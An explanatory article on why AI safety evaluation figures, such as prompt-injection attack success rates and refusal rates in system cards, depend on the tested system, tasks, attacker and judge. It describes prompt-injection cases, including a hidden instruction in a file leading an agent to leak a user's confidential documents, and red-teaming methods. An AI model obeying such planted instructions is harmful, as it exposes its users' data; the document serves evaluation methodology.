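# Why AI safety evaluation results hold only for the system, tasks, attacker and judge that were tested

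## What a safety evaluation result says

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does harmful things, or lets an attacker make it do them, under conditions that a tester has set. Companies that develop large language models run these tests before a release and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Most results are rates, such as the share of harmful requests that the system refused or the share of attacks that succeeded. Readers then apply the rate to settings that the tester never tried. Whether it holds there depends on conditions that readers cannot learn from the rate alone.

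In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 together with results on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material the model will read while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the attacks never succeeded in a coding setting, even after 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

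All of these figures appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, but the two tests used different attackers, so their results are less comparable than they look. Both attackers were versions of Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat wrongly described the second test as "that same attack" in a new place. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already held the original attacker to 0% in the graphical interface when it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic therefore worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger variant, which produced the 78.6% figure. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also held the original attacker to 0%.

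The 78.6% figure is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, not the chance that the 200th attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists only 14 scenarios, and the February percentages fit that count, with success in 11 of 14 without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them.

The card for Opus 4.6 holds further results from other settings. The table gives those for the model with extended thinking on.

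| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding | Shade | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface | Shade, original | 200 | 0% | not given |
| Graphical interface | Shade, stronger variant | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Graphical interface | Shade, stronger variant | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
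| Web browser | Anthropic's own adaptive attacker | 10 | 2.06% | not given |
| Tool use | Fixed attacks collected from human experts | 100 | 21.7% | not given |

A buyer who wants a single figure for Opus 4.6's robustness to prompt injection could accurately quote either 0% or 78.6% from Anthropic, but none of these numbers measures the model's overall robustness.

### Models, systems and rates

Strictly speaking, a model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Users almost always interact with a larger system, which runs the model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and sampling settings that control how much chance enters each answer. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Many systems also have safeguards, which are filters, classifiers, monitors and blocking rules placed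 around the model. The target bundle consists of all these parts, the serving set-up and the snapshot, which is the fixed set of weights that the tester used.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Someone who tested how often Fable helps with a cyberattack would learn little about Mythos, even though the weights are identical.

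A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse, whereas a prompt injection comes from a third party. Testers who play the attacker in either case are red teaming.

The success criterion defines what counts as a harmful outcome, and the judge is the person, program or model that applies the criterion to each output, with some error. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge marks as achieved, and the pass rate is one minus the ASR. Developers also publish pass rates for undisguised harmful requests. Anthropic reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.27% of single-turn harmful requests, with a margin of 0.07 percentage points. On another test, the same model had an ASR of 78.6%. The two results do not conflict, because the first test used plain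 requests and the second used a persistent adaptive attacker. The margin of error on the first result applies only to plain requests, so it does not indicate how the model would perform against such an attacker.

### The result as a function

It helps to write the measured rate as a function of four arguments:

measured rate = f(target bundle, task distribution, attacker model, judge)

The task distribution is the population of requests or situations the result is meant to cover, and the test set is a sample meant to represent it. The attacker model is the set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, access and skill, whether the attacker can adapt, and how many attempts the attacker can make.

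The 78.6% result comes from a test of the final snapshot of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, tools for operating a graphical interface, and no added safeguards. Fourteen scenarios represented the wider range of tasks. The attacker was the stronger variant of Shade, tuned against Claude, and it had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic does not describe the judge in that part of the card. For the browser test, it says the judge was a program inside the test environment that checked whether the injection worked.

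Three of the comparisons change only one thing. Switching the safeguards on changes the bundle and takes the count from 11 scenarios to 8. Replacing the original attacker with the stronger one changes the attacker model and takes the count from none to 11. Going from one attempt to 200 changes the budget, and the rate climbs from 17.8% to 78.6% because the attacker needs just one success. But the comparison that made the news, coding against graphical interface, changes the tasks, the tools and the attacker. VentureBeat concluded from it that narrow, constrained settings are the strongest and broad, autonomous ones the weakest. That may well be true, but the February figures cannot establish it, because nobody reported how the stronger attacker would have done in the coding environment.

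A model's measured attack success rate can also change even if the model does not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a 63% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Opus 4.6 card gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5, also after 100 attempts and on what appears to be the same benchmark. In the meantime, Anthropic had dropped direct injections, in which the user is the attacker, and had worked with Gray Swan to correct grading errors. The first change altered the tasks and the attacker model, and the second altered the judge. The thinking mode may also have differed, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the drop, but any of them could lower the rate without Opus 4.5 becoming safer.

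### Estimate and estimand

The function describes what a tester measured. What the tester wanted to know is usually something larger, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give that larger thing a precise form. They start from the threat model of computer security, a statement of what an attacker wants and can do, and make it probabilistic. For jailbreaking, a probabilistic threat model is a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*):

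- *s* is the true success criterion, an "oracle" that takes a response *R* to a harmful prompt *P* and returns 1 if the response really is undesirable and 0 if it is not.
- *D* is the goal distribution, a probability distribution over the harmful prompts that attackers might want answered.
- *C* is the set of conditions: the constraints, resources, information and other factors that govern the attack.

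Point this threat model at a system, and it fixes a quantity that the authors call the attack success probability. In the simplest case, with one response for each goal, it is

α = Pr[*s*(*R*; *P*) = 1],

where *P* is a random draw from *D* and *R* is the response that an attacker working under *C* obtains. This α is the estimand, the population quantity that the test is meant to estimate. The tester cannot observe it. What the tester can compute is an estimate, from *n* particular prompts and an actual judge *J*:

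ASR = (1/*n*) × [*J*(*R*₁; *P*₁) + … + *J*(*R*ₙ; *P*ₙ)].

The estimate differs from the estimand because it uses a finite list of prompts instead of the distribution *D*, and the fallible judge *J* instead of the oracle *s*. In practice, it also uses one attack tool, run on one occasion, to represent every attacker that *C* allows.

A confidence interval accounts for only part of the uncertainty in a result. The 14 graphical-interface scenarios are not a random sample of real computer use, and Anthropic describes them as simplified, with injections that the model can always discover. Even if they were a random sample of all such situations, an exact 95% confidence interval around 11 of 14 would be wide, running from about 49% to 95%. More scenarios of the same kind would narrow the interval without bringing its centre closer to the rate in real use. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same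 distinction when they say that their main concern is validity (bias and systematic mismeasurement) and not simply reliability (sampling variation).

### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical drug trial to distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. The descriptive claim is that a larger share of these patients survived on the new treatment. The inferential claim is that patients in general would survive longer on it, which generalises from the sample to a population. The evaluative claim is that the new treatment is superior, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and perhaps cost and access.

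Consider how the coding result for Opus 4.6 changes as one sentence grows more ambitious.

The statement "In Anthropic's coding scenarios, Shade did not get a single prompt injection past Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts per scenario" describes what happened in a test. Its accuracy depends on Anthropic having kept accurate records and on readers understanding that the judge decided whether an injection got "past" the model.

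The claim "Prompt injection does not work against Opus 4.6 in coding" is an inference from a test that recorded no successful attacks. It assumes that the test scenarios resemble the coding work people actually give the model, that Shade, the attacker in the test, is about as good as the attackers the model will face, that the judge missed no successes, and that the system in use matches the one tested. Even if all of this holds, the true success rate could be somewhat above zero.

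The claim "Opus 4.6 is safe to use as a coding agent" is evaluative. It relies on all the earlier assumptions and adds two more: that prompt injection is the danger that matters, or that someone has dealt with the others, and that the remaining risk is low enough for the purpose. Test data alone can't establish that the risk is low enough, because that is partly a decision about how much risk to tolerate. The choice of criterion matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it flawlessly, though the result would have no bearing on safety.

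In July 2026 Anthropic published results from a Shade coding test of 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts each. Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, gave way at least once in 23 scenarios with thinking on and in 38 with thinking off. The model and attacker may both have changed since February, so these figures do not refute the earlier zero, but they make it hard to read that zero as a sign that prompt injection in coding was solved for the Opus line.

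In July, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts in each. That result applies to Opus 5 inside Anthropic's Claude Cowork product with the strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used thinking and in 15 when it did not. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, makes a broader claim, hedged with "may", and leaves out the product and the safeguards.

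Over-generalising a result can also make a system look worse than it is. VentureBeat wrote that persistent adversaries breach the defences of Opus 4.6 "more than half the time", but that rate has been measured only for the stronger attacker in 14 simplified scenarios. Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments, where scenarios are more complex and attackers have fewer advantages, and in the Opus 5 card it calls its threat model "deliberately permissive". That expectation is reasonable, but it is also an inference, which Anthropic supports with an argument rather than a measured rate.

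### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

*Reality Check* (2025), a paper on new ways of evaluating AI, describes red teamers as using simulated attacks to identify vulnerabilities and to evaluate safety and security. These are two different jobs, and using one name for both has caused confusion. There were still significant questions about what "red teaming" meant when Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* to find out what the practice covers. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

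Red teamers looking for a vulnerability want what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", a single verified failure that establishes that the system can fail. For example, shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that an instruction hidden in a file could make the agent leak a user's confidential documents. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked with two different Claude models. The researchers had to identify the bundle they attacked and show an outcome that anyone would recognise as harmful, but they needed no goal distribution or fixed number of attempts. Their result would hold even if they had been unusually skilled, or lucky on the thousandth try. An unsuccessful search cannot support such a firm conclusion, because a better or more patient attacker might have found something.

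If the tester picks goals because they look promising, stops when something breaks, or lets one team try for an hour and another for a week, it is unclear what quantity the resulting percentage estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore criticize red teaming that produces numbers for comparison, and mostly do not criticize red teaming that searches for examples. They also note that Anthropic, in 2024, described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation.

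The tool-use result in the table, 21.7%, is the rate at which a selected set of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6. Thousands of expert red teamers had competed to break leading models, and Gray Swan selected from their attacks a subset that had worked on several models, not just the original target. Measuring the success rate of injections that circulate on ordinary web pages would require a different sample.

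## Which system was tested

Every published result comes with a model's name, but the name leaves most of the target bundle unspecified. The bundle has several parts, and a developer or customer can change almost any of them without changing the name.

### The parts of the bundle

Developers save many snapshots of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and outside testers often receive an early one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, received two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview and ran both on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one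 did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

System cards also combine results from different snapshots. Anthropic says the results in its Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, but AISI's cyber tests and the robustness tests of the cyber safeguards used an earlier one. The experts who probed Mythos 5 for biological and chemical risks mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which Anthropic had removed the harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic expected the final model's risky capabilities to be broadly similar, which is plausible, but it notes that it did not compare the two directly.

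The system prompt can affect results considerably. Anthropic sent harmful requests to Opus 5 through the API, the interface that programmers use, with no system prompt. It also tested the model with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, its consumer chat service. The share of harmful responses was 3.66% without a system prompt and 1.46% with the claude.ai prompt. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that Anthropic judged appropriate throughout rose from 69% to 90% with the prompt, with a margin of 9 points on each figure. In conversations about elections, it stayed at 91%.

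The ranking of the models also changed, with Sonnet 5 fourth of five on the API and first on claude.ai. The two settings differ in their use of thinking as well as in the system prompt. The API figures average runs with and without thinking, while the claude.ai figures cover only runs with thinking. Both sets of figures also leave out the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so neither exactly matches what claude.ai users encounter.

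Thinking is one of the sampling settings, and it can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection in coding better with thinking on. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and in 60 with it off.

Temperature, another such setting, controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and a random seed determines the random choices in a particular run. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed changed the label for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0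 and for 23.6% at temperature 1.

Higher temperatures did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, and Larsen suggests this may be because the answers became less coherent. So an average over many requests can stay fairly steady while the verdict on a single request changes. The unstable requests were mostly borderline ones, especially requests for copyrighted text. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the effect may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

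The scaffold also determines when a run ends, often by stopping it after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the corporate attack and a seven-step industrial one at different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Each tenfold increase improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

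A score at 10 million tokens is therefore lower than the same system would get with a larger budget. For a dangerous capability, this error is unsafe because it makes the system look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone willing to pay for more tokens. Testers sometimes accept this knowingly. In its long-running series of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. AISI has pointed out that testers who limit steps, tokens, time or spending are assuming that a larger budget would not change the result much.

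How much a larger token budget raises a model's score depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they allowed 10 million tokens instead of the typical 16,000. Scores on some benchmarks, including the research-level problems of FrontierMath, kept rising well past the typical budget, while scores on others rose less. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed small budget can hide progress between generations. The scaffold also let models submit answers repeatedly, which helped on all five benchmarks where the researchers examined it. Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on two of them.

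Safeguards can have a larger effect than any of these settings. When Mythos 5 worked in a browser without added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards on, they succeeded in none. The first figure is useful for studying the model, but no customer of Claude Cowork, the product used in the test, can run the model that way. Anthropic says Cowork always has at least some of these safeguards on.

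Results may also depend on the serving set-up, meaning the hardware and software that run the model and carry requests to it. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label from one run to another even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. Noise in the judge caused part of this, and small differences in how graphics processors round their arithmetic probably caused the rest.

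### Why a name does not identify a bundle

Customers who use a model over the internet do not control most of these parts. A provider may replace a hosted model's weights, revise a safety policy or alter the serving infrastructure without explicitly changing the version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) call such changes "silent updates" in *Test Before You Deploy*. They cite an Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. They also cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. That measure counts only code that runs exactly as delivered, so a change in either the code or the formatting of the answers could have lowered it.

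Chishti and colleagues' own evidence is weaker, since it comes from 25 prompts tried by hand on several Claude models. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change. But identical prompts also gave varying results across repeated runs, so chance would explain the difference just as well. A customer usually cannot tell whether the cause is chance or a change, because the web interface used in the study gives no fixed version identifier.

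A request can also reach a different model from the one it names. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discarded 2,000 records collected for Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The route mattered even when the right model answered. The scoring program could not read 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers when they came through OpenRouter, an intermediary, compared with 0.6% through Google's own Vertex AI. Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe in the main analysis, so a delivery problem can make the model look less safe there.

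### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had classifiers, programs that screen requests, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, though developers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

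*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes the problem this created for independent evaluators. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It counted those answers and published a blended score of 64.9, the highest in the index. Vals AI, another evaluator, published two sets of scores, first counting the answers from Opus 4.8 and then treating every refusal as a failure. The change lowered Fable 5’s score on the overall Vals AI index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the ranking from 2nd to 94th.

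Some simple algebra shows how much of the higher score belongs to the older model. Let *f* be the share of questions that the classifiers flagged, *a* the accuracy of Fable 5 on the rest, and *b* the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the flagged ones. If every question counts equally and both scores come from the same run, then

score with fallback = (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*

score with refusals as failures = (1 − *f*)*a*

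The difference, *fb*, is 37.62 percentage points. Neither *a* nor *b can exceed 100%, so *f* must lie between about 38% and 44%. Opus 4.8 gave about 40% (37.62 out of 93.18) of the correct answers behind the 93.18% score.

Evaluators on a third test, Agents' Last Exam, separately scored the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. When the evaluators included the flagged tasks, which Opus 4.8 had partly or wholly done, the pass rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate presumably changed because the set of tasks was different. Excluding the flagged tasks removes Opus 4.8's work from the result, but it also removes a particular kind of task.

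| Scoring rule | What happened to flagged requests | System that the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Blended score (Artificial Analysis; Vals AI, first set) | Opus 4.8 answered, and the answer counted | Fable 5 with fallback, much as in Anthropic's apps |
| Refusals as failures (Vals AI, second set) | Each counted as wrong | Fable 5 through the API on default settings |
| Untouched tasks only (Agents' Last Exam) | Evaluators left the task out | The underlying model, on tasks that the classifiers let through |

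Which score is most relevant depends on what the reader wants to know. The second row applies to a company that plans to call the API without a fallback, while the third is more useful for comparing the abilities of the underlying models. No row describes Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that AISI and METR, a research non-profit, tested that model, but evaluators who relied on public access could not.

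The bundle also changed within days. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, two days after the release. According to the changelog, requests flagged by the safeguard against frontier AI development now fell back to an Opus model, and this safeguard was "no longer different in nature" from the others. The changelog lists no change to the weights, and the product kept its name, but a test of that safeguard on launch day and the same test a week later would have examined two different systems. Whether the earlier result still counts after such an update depends on what the result was for.

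### What a scaffold does to a safety score

The Fable 5 scores came from different evaluators with different test sets. Gringras's experiment isolates the effect of the scaffold more cleanly by putting the same questions to the same models through different scaffolds. It covered six models and four configurations, with 60,112 scored evaluations in the analysis. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which leaves less room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but added one of the models and one benchmark later. The version of 1 October 2026 replaces earlier versions, which used a keyword rule to detect refusals and reported different figures.

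The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In the direct configuration, the model received the question in a single call. The ReAct scaffold let it reason in steps and use three simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions and answered each in a separate call, and the scaffold combined the results.

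Across all models and benchmarks combined, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The table shows each model's rate and how many percentage points each scaffold changed it by.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
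| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The map-reduce loss is 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, but the loss is still 5.6 points when that model is excluded from the results.

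Much of the loss seems to have occurred because the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras logged the calls for 150 questions, half of which had options. Options appeared in none of the inputs to the first worker call, in 3 of 148 to the second and in 5 of 125 to the third. The workers answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options that only it had received.

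To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered none. The dropped options therefore explain a large part of the loss for some models, though the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may also have helped.

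On the sycophancy benchmark, the average hid large, opposite changes in individual models. Under map-reduce, the pooled score rose by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. But Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models was 38 points when they were tested directly and about 2 points inside this scaffold.

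The missing options led Gringras to test the effect of answer format alone in a smaller, exploratory experiment with 4,400 records. Five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The format also changed which model ranked first on sycophancy, with GPT-5.2 ahead on multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones. Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones. A format effect usually comes from the tasks and the judge, but a scaffold that rewrites questions can make it part of the tested system without the tester noticing.

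Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The scaffold's share is small even though one of the four scaffolds lowers the safety rate by 7.3 points, a loss most deployers would want to know about. Single yes-or-no outcomes vary so much that they dwarf the differences between scaffolds. With about 74% of answers safe, the variance of single outcomes is 0.74 × 0.26, or roughly 0.19, while the variance between the four scaffold averages is about 0.0009. The ratio is a little under 0.5%, close to the reported figure.

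### Whether every configuration needs its own test

If any part of the bundle can change the result, testing every possible bundle is impractical. Six parts with four settings each would give 4,096 bundles, and providers keep altering them. But a company deploying a system runs only a few bundles and can test those. Regular patterns in the results can also reduce the number of tests needed. If performance rises steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, tests at a few budgets give a fair idea of performance at budgets in between, but not above the largest one tested.

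Some changes to a system barely matter, and a tester can show this with an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would have no practical effect on the decision. Two configurations count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. Gringras had registered a margin of 2 points either way. The interval for ReAct ran from a loss of 1.19 points to a loss of 0.30, so the loss was probably real but small enough to ignore by that standard. The multi-agent scaffold also passed.

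Failing to find a significant difference between two configurations does not show that they are equivalent, because a small test can miss a large effect. If pass rates are near 75% and each configuration gets separate questions, a tester would need about 8,000 answers per configuration for an 80% chance of confirming that two identical systems are within 2 percentage points of each other. Using the same questions for both configurations, as Gringras did, reduces that number.

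The scaffolds are equivalent to direct prompting only on average, and only over these models and benchmarks. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the equivalence margin. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on the bias questions whose text contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, a drop partly hidden by other gains. The ReAct result may be partly due to how little that scaffold did. It called the model again only after a tool call, and only about a quarter of the logged runs contained one.

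When testing time is limited, the experiments suggest retesting after changes that remove information or add forceful instructions before changes that only add steps. Scaffolds that pass on the whole question seem fairly safe to group together. When Gringras gave three workers the full question and then combined their answers, the multiple-choice total stayed at 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. In a small trial of 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, scores fell 4 points with a commercial map-reduce scaffold that showed the workers the original question, and 28 points with Gringras's own. The number of calls seems to matter less than what they contain. Chains of four calls with minimal instructions moved bias scores by no more than 4 points, but the same chains with aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered them by 2.3 to 22.0 points.

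Testing the parts separately will miss some problems, because the parts can interfere with each other. In a side test with GPT-5.2, Gringras found that a restrictive system prompt disabled another scaffold's main function in all ten cases tried. The margin for treating two systems as equivalent also has to suit the risk. A margin of two percentage points may be reasonable for a bias benchmark on which most models score around 90%. But 0.56% of prompt injection attempts against Opus 5 in coding succeeded, and with the same margin that rate could more than quadruple while the two systems still counted as equivalent.

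## Which tasks were tested

A tester who has fixed every part of the system still has to choose what to ask it. Even a test set that represents its task distribution well can give the wrong rate for deployment if people send different requests there.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two harassment rates that differ by a factor of about 300. On a benchmark of difficult conversations, 17.8% of the model's responses broke OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply in each, and labelled those replies automatically. From these labels, it estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the same policy.

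Both figures can be right. OpenAI built the benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The lower figure is a share of all turns, and presumably most turns have nothing to do with harassment. If the 17.8% rate held for all harassment-related turns, those turns would make up only 0.3% of traffic. Neither figure measures the failure rate on ordinary requests that touch on harassment.

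The traffic-based test resembles deployment more closely, but traffic changes over time, and these conversations came from users of an older model. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Thinking on its own past conversations, the rates differed from those in the production data, so OpenAI calls the method experimental. The test also leaves out the safeguards around the model, so the real rate should be lower.

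### How the mix changes an average

If a test covers several categories of request, the overall pass rate is a weighted average:

overall pass rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p* is the pass rate in a category and *w* is that category's share of the test set. The table shows the formula applied to two imaginary systems and two mixes of categories.

| | Pass rate, category 1 | Pass rate, category 2 | Overall, 90/10 mix | Overall, 50/50 mix |
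|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.9% | 80% | 97.9% | 90.0% |
| System B | 99% | 85% | 97.6% | 92.0% |

System A's failure rate rises from 2.1% to 10.0% although the system is the same. The ranking also changes, because System A leads only if category 1 makes up more than about 85% of the requests.

In practice, the weights often depend on which prompts were available. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) combines 1,840 unsafe questions from public benchmarks: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 1,200 from two parts of BeaverTails and 200 from XSTest. BeaverTails supplies 65% of any simple average over the set, a share that reflects the choice of sources rather than what people ask. *Chain of Risk* (2026), which pools seven public sources, reduces one form of this problem by removing repeated prompts and lightly modified attack templates, so that no single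 source or style counts too heavily. It also keeps four other sources separate to check whether its findings carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

### Sampling error and reworded prompts

Even with a sensible mix, a small test set gives an imprecise rate. If the *n* prompts are independent draws and the true pass rate is *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate language model safety, gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

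That calculation assumes that every prompt adds new information. Many test sets contain several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if versions of one request are no more alike in outcome than any two prompts, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With *m* versions of each request, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

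design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of each of 50 seed requests, 1,000 prompts in all, and the correlation between results on versions of the same seed, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the test is about as precise as one with 95 independent prompts. At a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, whereas the formula for independent prompts would give 1.9. Writing more versions of the same seeds hardly helps, because with 50 seeds and this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 100. Adding 50 more seeds, with 20 versions each, would double the effective sample size.

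SORRY-Bench has this structure. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), its developers reworded each of 440 instructions in 20 ways, including translation, encoding and persuasion, to produce more than 8,800 test items. If ρ were 0.5 there as well, those items would provide about as much information as 840 independent ones. The rewordings are still useful because they show whether a refusal depends on phrasing. Testers who record which seed each prompt came from can estimate ρ from their own results and widen the margin of error accordingly.

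### Small and inconsistent test sets

Most public safety datasets are small. Beyer and colleagues found that the commonly used ones typically hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on only part of a set. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that many papers describe how the prompts were chosen poorly or not at all. Anyone comparing a new method with an old one may then have to rerun the old one on a different subset.

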